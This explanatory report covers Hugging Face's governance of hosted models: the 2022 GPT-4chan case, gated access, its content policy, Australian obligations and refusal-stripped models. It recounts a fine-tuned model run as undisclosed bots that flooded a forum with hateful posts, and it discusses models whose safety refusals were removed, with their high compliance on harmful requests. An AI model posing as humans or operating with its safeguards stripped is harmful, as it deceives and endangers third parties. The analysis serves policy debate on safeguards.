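# How Hugging Face governs the AI models it hosts: gated access, content policy and takedowns

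## What Hugging Face hosts, and the GPT-4chan dispute of 2022

Hugging Face runs the largest public site for sharing artificial intelligence models. The company started in 2016 with a chatbot for teenagers and, according to SiliconANGLE, opened its model-sharing site, the Hub, in 2020. Anyone can upload a model to the Hub and anyone else can download it, much as programmers share code on GitHub. Each upload gets a repository, a public page with a file store behind it. The uploader usually adds a model card, which describes the model, its intended uses and its limits. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the Hub had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million apps, and over 18 million users.

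Hugging Face does not vet each upload in advance, but authors can gate their files so that only users who accept conditions or win approval can open them. A content policy forbids some material, and staff can hide, disable or remove uploads that break it. Hugging Face introduced many of these controls during or after a June 2022 dispute over one model, GPT-4chan.

A user of the Hub can download a model's weights or, for some models, use a Space. The weights are the large file of numbers that makes up most of a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machine, retrain it and pass it on, and Hugging Face cannot recall it. A Space is an app on the Hub that runs a model on a server while the visitor types into a browser. Using one requires no download or technical skill, and its operator can switch it off at any time. Having the weights gives a user far more control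 over the model, but many more people can use a Space. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from practical access. Even when a developer releases a model's weights to everybody, practical access still depends on who has the computers to run them and the skill to set them up.

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face set out six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). At the first, the developer keeps the model entirely in-house. The second is staged release, in which outsiders get the model step by step. The third is hosted access through the developer's own site, and the fourth is access through an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The fifth is a downloadable model, and the sixth is a fully open one. The last two are easy to confuse. The *International AI Safety Report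 2026* (2026) notes that most models described as "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers publish the weights but not the training code and data. The Hub deals mainly in the last two levels, but a Space or a demo on a model's page amounts to hosted access, so one repository can offer both a download and a browser demo, and Hugging Face can turn off either one separately.

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the Hub would stay open to models from every builder and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. The deal has not closed. In late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a basic distribution point for AI and use it against rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B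 Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still aimed to close in the first half of 2027, subject to regulators' approval.

### A model trained on 4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube following, wanted a model that wrote like the users of /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist and antisemitic posts are common. He took GPT-J, a language model that the research group EleutherAI had released for download, and fine-tuned it, meaning that he continued its training on a narrower body of text. The Next Web reported that this text was over 134.5 million posts from three and a half years of /pol/. *Automated Trolling*, an academic article on the case, notes that the dataset was also public. Kilcher named the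 result GPT-4chan.

Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/ without telling anyone. One bot, which appeared under a Seychelles flag, soon drew suspicion, partly because it kept leaving replies with no text. Users took longer to notice that nine more bots were running alongside it. In 24 hours the nine wrote about 15,000 posts, by his count more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. After an upgrade and another day of posting, the total passed 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads.

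On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video about this. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student, wrote the fullest chronology, *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy*, for The Gradient. It recounts that Kilcher also released the trained model on the Hub, code for running it on a server, and a website where anyone could try it, but not the code for the bots. In contrast to the video, his model card warned that the model would very likely produce hate speech and strongly advised against deploying it without strict limits.

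A few days after the upload, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said on Twitter that Kilcher had contacted the company beforehand. Tunstall added that the company was still building a gating feature and probably should have asked Kilcher to wait.

### Warnings, a gate, then a block

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, raised concerns on Twitter within hours of the video. The argument then moved to the repository's discussion page, where KCramer, in *Decision to Post*, asked why Kilcher had thought it a good idea to let the model make 30,000 unfiltered posts. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, admitted in the thread that the company, like most machine learning researchers, was "just scratching the surface when it comes to ethics reviews", and asked readers to help correct its mistakes.

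Delangue first said, after what he described as a lot of internal debate, that the model could stay on two conditions. The model card and the video had to warn clearly about the model and about /pol/, and the inference widget had to be removed. The widget let any visitor to the model's page type some text and read what the model wrote next.

Hugging Face closed the demo but left the weights free to download, which was a strange choice because a demo is the one form of access that a host can watch, slow down or close. Closing it did stop abuse by people with no programming skill, who could use the widget but could do little with the file. It did not stop people who were able to run a bot army. A participant in the thread called smurtis argued that single messages typed into a widget were less dangerous than the vastly larger number that someone holding the model could generate and spread automatically.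 Since a gate was already planned, smurtis suggested disabling the model until it was ready. Two others agreed, one of them noting that the model already had more than a thousand downloads.

Hugging Face chose to speed up work on the gate instead. On 7 June Delangue announced on Twitter that a rushed first version, the first job his Paris engineers had taken on after waking up, was live. He added in the thread that it now covered GPT-4chan. One user complained that they still could not load the model after clicking the gate's button, and it is unclear whether the gate had a bug or Hugging Face had already begun its next step.

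Hugging Face then blocked all downloads, Delangue told Vice for *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). By then the model had been downloaded more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient. Kilcher opened a separate thread on the repository titled "Conditions for availability", which still appears in users' activity lists on Hugging Face. The company ultimately kept the model blocked because it "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would hold people to research use, as quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

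Press accounts of this sequence are imprecise. Hugging Face disabled downloads of the model but left the repository's page up, with a notice beginning "Access to this model has been disabled". Long afterwards, Kilcher's profile on Hugging Face still listed the repository, with an update dated August 2023. The Next Web, however, wrote that Hugging Face had removed the model, and AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* described it as "taken down". According to the rest of the notice, using the model to generate hate speech, spam or harassment on sites that prohibit bots is a misuse. This is a condition on users, who could no longer download the model, and the notice does not mention any rule that the upload itself had broken.

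### What did this model make possible?

Oakden-Rayner objected to free access to the model, though not to anyone building a 4chan model or studying how it behaved. The model had already posted tens of thousands of abusive messages on a forum full of teenagers, none of whom had agreed to take part, and she argued that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment. Because the risk had been demonstrated, she wanted people to apply for the model file and explain their research, as they do for sensitive medical data.

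Kilcher answered that the Hub was just storage and had played no part in the 4chan experiment. He then asked whether she could name one concrete harm that came from having this model available and would not be possible with GPT-2, GPT-J, or a simple database of swear words. The rest of the dispute was about this question.

Kilcher's own account makes the comparison with swear words easy to dismiss. In the video, he praised GPT-4chan for responding to context and for talking coherently about events later than its training data. A list of slurs can't do either, and it would not have kept a board's users guessing for two days.

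GPT-J is a much better comparison. Kilcher had started from that model, and both it and the 4chan dataset were free to download. A competent programmer could have repeated his training run, as one commenter in the thread said when calling the gate pointless. Strictly speaking, GPT-4chan made nothing possible that had been impossible in May, but it did save its users some work. The project took roughly three months, according to messages on Kilcher's Discord server that Kurenkov read. Some of that time must have gone into the bots and the testing, but the trained file saved the next person a good part of it. Kurenkov argued that the release amounted to the first several steps of building a hate speech bot, steps that someone who could program but knew little about AI would have found hard.

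Kathryn Cramer, the University of Vermont graduate student who opened the thread, tested how readily the model produced abuse by giving the demo four harmless tweets as prompts. She judged three of the replies toxic. One was only a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. From this she guessed that some 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic, though four prompts are weak evidence for that estimate. Nobody in the thread ran the same tweets through GPT-J, which would have been the most direct reply to Kilcher. Still, a model tuned on 134 million posts from /pol/ surely takes less prompting to produce abuse than the general model it was built on, and Kilcher himself was calling it the most horrible model on the internet.

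Kilcher reasonably answered concerns about automation by pointing out that he had not released the bot code, that most sites require a login, and that even 4chan had eventually blocked him. He also told Vice that the model was hard to direct at a particular person and useless for a targeted campaign. That may be true, but a model can flood a forum without targeting anyone. Arthur Holland Michel, who writes on AI for the International Committee of the Red Cross, worried about what a coordinated team of a hundred could do if one person could produce 30,000 posts in a few days.

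None of the critics in these exchanges answered the demand to see actual harm with a case of a third party misusing the file. That proves very little, because the file had been uploaded only a few days earlier. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was foreseeable and that waiting for an instance of it missed the point.

A reader commenting on the essay in The Algorithmic Bridge took a harder line than Kilcher. The reader argued that sharing a model is telling people how to do some mathematics, and that if one of them then hurts somebody, only that person is to blame. On this view, a host owes the public nothing until there is a particular victim. Oakden-Rayner held nearly the opposite view, that "model custodians" such as Hugging Face should be accountable for how people use what they host.

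Delangue took a middle position. He called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it. But he saw value in the model itself. He wrote that it showed the field what training on such text does, could help researchers study parts of the web that other models had already been trained on, and had exposed a weakness in TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. GPT-4chan had beaten both GPT-J and the far better known GPT-3 on that test.

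That last benefit looks weak. Kurenkov pointed out that all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so a model could score higher merely by forgetting what it knew and answering more randomly. On the written version, an irrelevant answer counts as truthful so long as it asserts nothing false. Hate speech detection is a stronger research case, since scientists do train models to produce abuse so that filters can learn from it. But the projects of this kind that Kurenkov lists had published their methods without releasing such a model. Delangue's defence justifies giving the model to researchers but not letting anyone download it, and Hugging Face stopped defending open downloads within days.

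### The statement and the copies

On 21 June 2022 Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Rob Reich, a philosopher there, circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan", which hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed. "Deployment" meant the bots, which Delangue had condemned two weeks earlier. Signing the statement committed people to little on whether a public site should host such a model, which was the question Hugging Face had to answer.

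The block did not stop the model from circulating. It had already been downloaded more than 1,400 times, and Hugging Face could do little more than stop distributing it. Several people had copied the model before the downloads stopped and had made it available elsewhere. One of them explained in the thread that they had done so because they thought the model should be allowed.

Models similar to GPT-4chan have since appeared on the Hub. One developer offers newer models trained on 4chan posts, excluding those from /pol/, with a disclaimer limiting the models to research. Another has remade GPT-4chan as a gated model and promises to admit only verifiable researchers, institutions and safety teams, case by case. Hugging Face looked for a way to restrict access like this in 2022 but gave up.

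## How gated repositories work

Anyone can read a gated repository's model card and see which files it holds, but only users who have been granted access can download them. Hugging Face rushed out this feature in June 2022, and it is now a standard setting available to every author. Hugging Face's documentation page *Gated models* explains how access requests work.

A new model has no gate. To add one, the author enables access requests on the model's settings page. Visitors then see a notice with the author's conditions in place of the files. To get access, they must log in to a Hugging Face account and click a button to agree, which sends their username and email address to the author. They can do this only in a browser, but a program can then fetch the files with a token from an account that has access. Each person must request access individually, even if colleagues in the same organisation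 already have it.

Under automatic approval, the default, visitors can access the files as soon as they agree. Under manual approval, the request joins a pending list until the author accepts or rejects it. Authors can also use a script to process requests. When Meta first released its Llama 2 models, people applied on Meta's own website, and Hugging Face suggests that other authors with demanding checks do something similar. Some authors charge for access by taking payment elsewhere and then granting the buyer access.

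Authors can add their own questions as text boxes, tick boxes, date fields, country lists or drop-down menus. The sample form in the documentation asks for a company, a country and an intended use, and has a tick box for agreeing not to use the model commercially. Under automatic approval, nobody reads the answers before the files open, so choosing "Other" instead of "Research" as the intended use doesn't delay access. Authors can also block visitors from the European Union, for instance because a licence forbids distribution there. Hugging Face determines a visitor's location from their IP address, which a VPN can disguise.

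In either mode, the author can withdraw access at any time and without notice. A rejected user cannot apply again, even if their only mistake was filling in the form badly. A Stanford laboratory that hosts gated medical models raised this problem in 2025, in a forum thread also called *Gated Models*. The laboratory could not explain its rejections, because the website had no box for a reason and applicants never saw the reasons the laboratory sent by script. By October 2026 Hugging Face had added a "reset", which cancels the earlier decision, emails the user and lets them apply again.

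Withdrawing access stops further downloads, but it does nothing about a copy already on the user's disk.

### Who decides

Hugging Face gives authors what its documentation calls "complete control over model access". They decide whether to gate a model, write the conditions for access, and accept or reject requests. The procedure does not include a review of any of this by Hugging Face staff.

GPT-4chan is the clearest exception. Delangue wrote in the thread that KCramer opened that the company had "just enabled it for this model", so Hugging Face, not Kilcher, chose to gate it. A year later, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) described a gentler approach. When users flag a model as high risk, the company considers making it less visible, asking the author to turn on the gate or make the model private, or disabling access. Another version of the same text from Hugging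 Face has "gating access" in place of the request, which would mean staff doing it themselves. The company can evidently impose a gate, but its published wording does not settle when it would do so over an author's objection.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, wants hosts to take more responsibility. Its *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that developers match access to the risk of each tool, and that platforms hosting biological tools run access procedures consistent with the framework. On the Hub, a developer can upload a risky biology model without gating it or asking anyone first.

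Because authors decide who gets access to their models, the work of vetting applicants also falls to them. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, doubted that small developers would have the resources or motivation to verify strangers on a platform's behalf. Meta can build an application system, but a doctoral student who has just published a model probably has more pressing work than checking several hundred email addresses.

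### Licences, mailing lists and vetting

Authors use the gate for quite different reasons, and only some of them are trying to keep anyone out.

One reason to gate a repository is to record that users accepted its licence. BigCode, a project that builds models for writing computer code, made users accept its terms before they could download its StarCoder model. Gorwa and Veale explain that a contract someone has clicked to accept is generally more enforceable than terms merely posted on a website. Stanford's Shah Lab also requires visitors to agree to all the terms of its health data licence before they can open the files of *gpt-base-2048-clmbr*, a model trained on patients' health records.

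Many licences on the Hub restrict what people do with a model, whereas traditional open-source licences mostly govern copying and changing the software. The best known are the OpenRAIL (open responsible AI) licences, which let people download, modify and share a model but list forbidden uses. Under the version Gorwa and Veale examined, users lose their rights if, for example, they use the model to try to predict criminality, to predict people's health to price their insurance, or to make realistic fakes of people without declaring them. Hugging Face promotes these licences. According to figures Gorwa and Veale cite, the share of model repositories using one rose from 0.54% in late September 2022 to 9.81% four months later.

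An author can attach an OpenRAIL licence without a gate. Adding a gate makes the user's consent explicit, but it does not let the author see what happens on the user's computer, so most breaches will go unnoticed unless the user publishes the results. Gorwa and Veale pointed out that a platform has no good way to make authors enforce their own licences. The platform then has to enforce them itself and decide what counts as a "realistic" fake.

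Other authors mainly want to know who their users are. pyannote, which makes software that works out who is speaking when in a recording, gates a model released under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive licences. In its notice, pyannote promises that the model will always remain open-source and says it will use the details people submit to learn about its users and occasionally email them about paid services. This gate is essentially a mailing-list sign-up form, so it makes no sense to count it as a safety measure.

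A third group vets users for risk. *BioSafe-Guard*, which the Hub user quanshu01 released in 2026, is a filter that flags requests to design toxins, so that another AI system can refuse them. The developer reviews every access request by hand, asks for an institutional address and a description of the intended use, and declines incomplete forms. A safety filter can itself be misused, because somebody who has it can test wordings against it until one gets through. The access conditions forbid redistributing the model or using it to help get around biosecurity screening. However, the model card puts the model under a Creative Commons licence that normally lets people share copies for non-commercial purposes, so the two sets of terms seem to conflict.

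The developer of the GPT-4chan remake, frzr-labs, vets applicants for the weights, but the model's public page links to a website where anyone can try it. Hugging Face's first response to the original model in 2022 was the reverse, restricting online use but leaving the weights available to download. The remake's OpenRAIL licence forbids sending the weights to anyone "without their prior consent", meaning the recipient's consent. Read literally, this lets an approved user pass the weights to anyone who agrees to receive them and acknowledges the disclaimer.

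### The medical model

Oakden-Rayner proposed a much stricter process for GPT-4chan, based on how researchers get access to medical data. In the thread KCramer opened, she said that applicants register, describe their proposed research and sign a data use agreement. For MIMIC, a collection of hospital patients' records, they must also pass a course in human research ethics.

PhysioNet, the site that distributes MIMIC, still works in a similar way. Georgia Tech's *CoE and BME co-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Makerspace Hackathon* (2026) lists the steps for students who wanted PhysioNet data for a hackathon in May 2026. They had to take an ethics course from the training provider CITI, upload the completion report, apply for credentials, and name a supervisor or faculty adviser as a reference. Projects using MIMIC-style clinical data also required a signed agreement, and the university told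 students to allow several business days. For one project that used both PhysioNet and Hugging Face, the Hugging Face dataset required only an account and was available immediately.

A click-through gate requires only that the applicant accept an agreement, which they may do under a false name. Nobody reviews a research plan, and the applicant doesn't need to take a course or have a supervisor vouch for them. Most importantly, nobody decides whether to approve or refuse the request.

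Authors who choose manual approval can add most of the missing checks themselves. Users who request access to *gpt-base-2048-clmbr*, for example, must provide a CITI certificate, obtained through the same process that PhysioNet uses, and a link for verifying it. Oakden-Rayner's proposal is therefore already feasible on the Hub for any author willing to do the checking, though Hugging Face does not require it.

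Even PhysioNet's system for medical data relies on trust after the download. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) reminds researchers that their agreement forbids sharing the data with third parties, including online AI services. Like a model author on the Hub, PhysioNet cannot retrieve a leaked file. But it knows who its users are, so a student who leaks patient records must answer to a supervisor and a university, whereas someone who joined the Hub with a throwaway email address risks losing the account.

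### Three people at the gate

Suppose an author restricts a model to research use and asks applicants for their affiliation and purpose. Three people want the model: an honest researcher, someone who plans to misuse it and will lie on the form, and someone who has found an ungated copy.

Under automatic approval, an honest researcher gives some contact details and can start the download within about a minute. Manual approval can delay her or keep her out, even though the gate is meant to admit people like her. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a 2024 forum thread, a user had been waiting for access to several Llama models and did not know when to expect an answer. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, from August 2026, an applicant who described non-commercial university research on robotics asked Meta to reconsider its refusal of access to SAM 3, a model that picks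 out objects in images. A month earlier, another rejected applicant complained in *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access* that the Hub would not accept a corrected form. These are the applicants' own accounts, and Meta may have had good reasons for the refusals.

Automatic approval admits people who lie on the form as quickly as people who tell the truth. The author might later spot a suspicious answer and withdraw access, but by then the liar has the file. This is a serious weakness for models that have had their refusals removed and are behind click-through gates. How well manual approval works depends on whether the author asks for something hard to fake. Anyone can invent a research project in two sentences, but a university email address is harder to fake, and a certificate that the author can look up is harder still.

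Gorwa and Veale noted in 2023 that model-sharing sites did not verify users' contact details, and suggested that a gate of this kind might be little more than "friction theatre". They doubted that login walls would work unless sites also limited how many accounts each person could open, since a rejected user could otherwise return under another name. "Theatre" is a little too harsh for manual gates with real checks, and even a click-through gate may deter someone acting on impulse. It also gives the model's author a name or address to follow up if misuse is discovered, though a careful liar will have given a useless one.

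The third person never sees the form, so the approval mode makes no difference to them. In the thread about slow Llama approvals, somebody suggested looking for ungated versions of the same models, such as those from Unsloth, a company that makes tools for retraining models. Similarly, a participant in the GPT-4chan thread had pointed a locked-out user to a copy on GitHub and the Internet Archive.

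Much copying is harmless, and many licences allow it. For instance, soniqo.audio's *Pyannote Community-1 Core ML* is a version of a pyannote speech pipeline converted for Apple devices. People who download it there do not fill in pyannote's own form, so pyannote misses some names for its mailing list. Copying is much more serious when a model is dangerous if misused, because a single approved user who uploads the file elsewhere can let others download it without being vetted by the author.

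How often this happens is unknown. Hugging Face's documentation gives no count of gated repositories, and Gorwa and Veale studied individual disputes without measuring how many copies circulate outside the gate. The gate's effect on misuse is therefore unmeasured. Download figures are little help. The page of the GPT-4chan remake showed six downloads in a month when its gate was in place, but that number excludes copies shared elsewhere and doesn't show how many applicants the developer turned away. A useful study would have to count automatic and manual gates separately, exclude those that only collect email addresses, and search for copies of the remaining models.

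## What the content policy forbids and how it is enforced

When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan in June 2022, it had no content policy that covered such a case, as Gorwa and Veale noted, but it had one a year later. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), dated 15 June, the company explained that models need more forethought than static content because moderators have to anticipate how people might use a model. It named consent as the policy's core value.

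Consent here means that visitors should not encounter violent or sexual material they never asked for, and that people should have a say in how others use their image, work and private information. The idea works well for a sexual deepfake, since one can ask whether the person shown agreed to it. It helps much less with a model that writes code for breaking into computers, because whether anyone consented depends on how each user applies the code. Companies pay security testers to attack their systems, but someone else could use the same code to commit a crime.

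### The forbidden categories

Everyone who uses the Hub agrees to the content policy, because Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) makes the company's other policies part of the contract. Hugging Face calls material the policy forbids "Restricted Content" and reserves the right to act on it immediately.

ConductAtlas, a monitoring service that stores dated copies of companies' terms, reproduces much of Hugging Face's list of banned content in *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Users may not upload content that harms people, promotes hatred or discrimination, or harasses anyone. The policy bans sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", all sexual content involving minors, terrorist content, and content that glorifies violence. It also bans infringing intellectual property and publishing private information, such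 as someone's home address. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* quotes a further clause that bans fraudulent or intentionally deceptive content, including phishing and disinformation.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids "content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Both rules appear under the heading "Platform Abuse, Security Violations and Spam", which also covers cryptomining and offering rewards for likes. They seem written for people who abuse the Hub's servers or upload a virus, but Hugging Face now has to use them to decide whether to host a model that writes viruses for anyone who asks.

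Hugging Face can remove models and other content that break none of the listed rules. Under a clause in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, it may moderate content outside the list as machine learning raises new problems, again with consent as the core value. The 2022 terms go further and allow the company to remove anything at its sole discretion "if we have a concern".

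### From a report to a decision

To report a repository, a user opens a menu on its page, picks a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or "other") and describes the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion. Reports about individual comments go to the company's moderation team instead.

Public reporting seems poorly suited to the most serious complaints. A public thread lets the author answer and other people add evidence, which is useful when the dispute is about a misleading model card. But a woman who finds a model trained to produce sexual images of her would have to say so on the model's page, where everyone who came for the model can read her complaint. Private reports are possible, at least in practice. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee, no-mad, told the owner of one Space that staff had acted after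 receiving one.

That case also shows that Hugging Face prefers fixing a page to removing it. Staff found images in the Space's gallery that broke the policy, so they flagged the Space but let the owner keep editing it. They asked the owner to delete the images or add safeguards, then reply to their comment to have the page reinstated. Staff also suggested checking users' images before displaying them. Hugging Face had set out this approach in 2023, when it asked repository owners to make reasonable efforts to deal with reports.

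ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes the policy's options for staff who decide to go further. They can ask the author for changes, "unrank" the content so that fewer people come across it, add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, remove the content or disable access to it, restrict interactions, and suspend or terminate the account. The list is open-ended, and although it no longer mentions gating, it doesn't rule it out.

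The tag puts a warning in front of the repository. Visitors can click "View Content" to get past it, or turn the warnings off in their settings. Because the tag helps people avoid material they would rather not see but does not block access, it makes sense for legal pornography but very little sense for a tool that harms people outside the Hub.

Under the 2022 terms, Hugging Face tries to delete the contents of a closed account's repositories within 90 days, but it does not delete copies other users made. Staff have to find and deal with each copy separately.

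Copyright complaints have a separate process. The rights holder sends Hugging Face a takedown notice, and the uploader can send a counter-notice. If the counter-notice meets the legal requirements, the company informs the rights holder, who then has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to the policy text that ConductAtlas quotes.

Other appeals follow a less defined process. An author can email the company's legal team with arguments and evidence, or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body, as European Union law allows. Hugging Face promises to review complaints diligently, but ConductAtlas found no timetable for these reviews and no promise of notice before a suspension.

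### The Australian duty

Most of the policy applies to content that users have already uploaded. But before uploading anything, particularly a model or dataset, they must also "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that somebody could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material.

The clause closely follows Australian law. The *Designated Internet Services* industry standard (2024), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, took effect in December 2024. It covers "model distribution platforms", which make models available and let users upload them. These platforms must write the duty into their terms and enforce it when they learn of a breach. If a case goes to court, they must produce evidence of what they did. They must also take appropriate action, which can mean limiting access, when they learn that an account holder or a user in Australia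 has used a hosted model to make this material.

The standard is otherwise lenient towards model hosts. Unlike some other services, they do not have to carry out an initial risk assessment or run systems that detect known child abuse images. A host that lets visitors generate images in the browser, as Hugging Face does with Spaces, also falls outside the stricter category for generative AI services.

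eSafety had warned Hugging Face that Australians were misusing models it hosted to create child sexual exploitation material. Some of the material made with models from sites like the Hub depicted real children and survivors of abuse. The regulator announced the change of terms on 27 November 2025, a date given in Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued enforcement action against technology company*. If Hugging Face does not act on breaches, eSafety can seek penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

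GitHub resisted the same duty. In letters from 2025 that appear in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), it argued that it had not built its site to distribute models and that it blocks ordinary files larger than 100 MiB. eSafety replied that distributing models need only be one of a service's purposes, so this argument would not work for Hugging Face. GitHub also made a stronger objection, that a site cannot detect misuse of a model it does not run. Hugging Face has the same limitation once a user has downloaded the weights, so in practice it will mostly learn of misuse from police, regulators, researchers or victims.

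The more natural reading of the policy is that the duty binds all users, not only Australians. The sentence is addressed to "you" and names no country. eSafety announced that the duty applies to "all account holders", and an internal summary in its *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) refers to users uploading powerful models without mentioning where they live. However, ConductAtlas labels the clause as one for "Australian users", which suggests that the policy mentions Australia nearby. Australian law does not require a worldwide rule, since the standard applies only so far as a service reaches users in Australia. If a heading or introductory line limits the clause to Australians, the broader reading is wrong.

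It is also unclear when Hugging Face added the clause. The policy is dated 10 April 2025, as ConductAtlas notes, more than seven months before eSafety announced the change. Hugging Face may have added the clause in April, when the Australian standard was already in force, and eSafety may have publicised it late. But eSafety wrote that the company "has now changed" its terms and would have to enforce them "from now on", which suggests that Hugging Face edited the policy later and left the old date in place. ConductAtlas first stored the policy in May 2026, too late to settle the question. Changes take effect ten days after Hugging Face posts them, so if the date was not updated, users cannot tell from it when the duty began.

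### Rules for posts, applied to tools

In 2023, Gorwa and Veale identified the underlying difficulty, which is that a model can both contain content and act as an open-ended tool. Generative models sometimes memorise or reconstruct material from their training data, which could make a host liable for private or copyrighted material in a model file. People can also use a model in ways its developer never intended. One harmful image distresses the people who see it, but someone can connect a model to an automated system and produce such images indefinitely.

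Moderators can review a post by looking at it, but a model's weights are just numbers. To find out what the model does, they have to run it, and the result depends on what they type. The Space with the offending gallery was an easy case because staff could point to the images and the owner could delete them, but removing a model's ability to make such images is harder.

Automated scanning has the same limit. Hugging Face works with a security company, Protect AI, which scans models for malicious code that could damage the computer of anyone who opens them. The scans check only the file's contents, so a model that will write ransomware on request can still pass.

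Moderators have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a model's name, model card and sample outputs. GitHub openly relies on such evidence in *Synthetic media and AI tools*, which bans projects designed for making child abuse material, terrorist propaganda or NCII with AI, and also those that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" such uses. GitHub's staff consider how a project is configured and marketed. Hugging Face's hacking clause uses only the words "designed to", which leaves open what a general-purpose model is designed to do.

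### Models with refusals removed

Developers train most chat models to decline harmful requests, but other people alter open-weight models to remove this behavior and share the results on the Hub. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models there with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026).

These models mostly do what their labels promise. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories and tested 20 modified models on unsafe prompts, including requests for election disinformation and instructions for crimes. On average the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests, against 19.2% for unmodified ones. (That study's search terms included "roleplay", so its higher count does not mean that the number of such models has since fallen.)

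A model that complies with a harmful request may still give a useless answer, but the underlying models are becoming more capable. Stokel-Walker cites a September 2026 test by the AI company Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, produced working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

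Removing a model's refusals lets it answer requests it would otherwise reject, whether about malware, medicine or a violent short story, but adds nothing to its knowledge of hacking. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals and considers them censorship, told Stokel-Walker that the process turns a model into "an answering machine". On that account, the typical model with refusals removed is not "designed to" gain unauthorised access to computers, so it does not break the rule. The phrase about content that "attempts to" generate malicious code does not cover such a model either, because a model generates nothing until somebody prompts it. If the ability to write malware were enough, Hugging Face would have to ban most good coding models.

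The rule should at least apply to uploaders who announce a hostile purpose, and it apparently did in early October 2026, when Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. But the Hub still hosted another version of GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, with its refusals removed, behind a gate that asked users to accept conditions. The uploader claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The two versions may have differed in more than their names, but an uploader could reasonably conclude that Hugging Face took the first one down because of its name.

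Hugging Face applied the rule unevenly, even if it was only a rule about names. Models from other developers stayed up although their pages also advertised them for offensive security. "Offensive security" usually means hired, authorised hacking, so some of these models may have had an honest purpose. That purpose is harder to believe in for one model, whose creators said it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what a victim types) in their tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. Perhaps somebody had reported only that one.

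The Australian clause might fit these models better because it concerns risk rather than purpose. Safety training teaches models to refuse requests for child abuse stories and terrorism instructions, among other things, and the Australian definitions cover written material as well as images. An uploader who removes every refusal and adds no other safeguard has hardly taken "appropriate steps to minimise the risk". Read literally, the clause could cover a large share of the models with refusals removed. However, the examples in eSafety's announcement were about images, and Hugging Face evidently does not read the clause so broadly, since thousands of these models were still on the Hub eight months later.

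### Should the Hub host them?

The best argument for hosting these models is that removing them would not stop a capable criminal. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites one team that stripped most of the protections from a large model for under $200, and another that did the same to a smaller model in about an hour on a consumer graphics card. Removal would also inconvenience people with good reasons to want the models. Security staff need realistic attack code to test their own defences, and a model that keeps refusing is little help. Researchers use altered models to study what safety training does and how easily it fails. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped lay the scientific basis for these alterations, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

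Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he objects to supplying everyone with models that have already had them removed. He calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, worries because open-weight models are now nearly as good as the best closed ones.

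Woodward has the stronger argument. As with GPT-4chan, most people who would misuse such a model will not build one themselves. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that more than half of the modified models came in a file format suited to home computers, so anyone with an ordinary laptop can run many of them. There is no equally convenient supply elsewhere. The study found that only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large service that gives users access to models running in the cloud, was uncensored.

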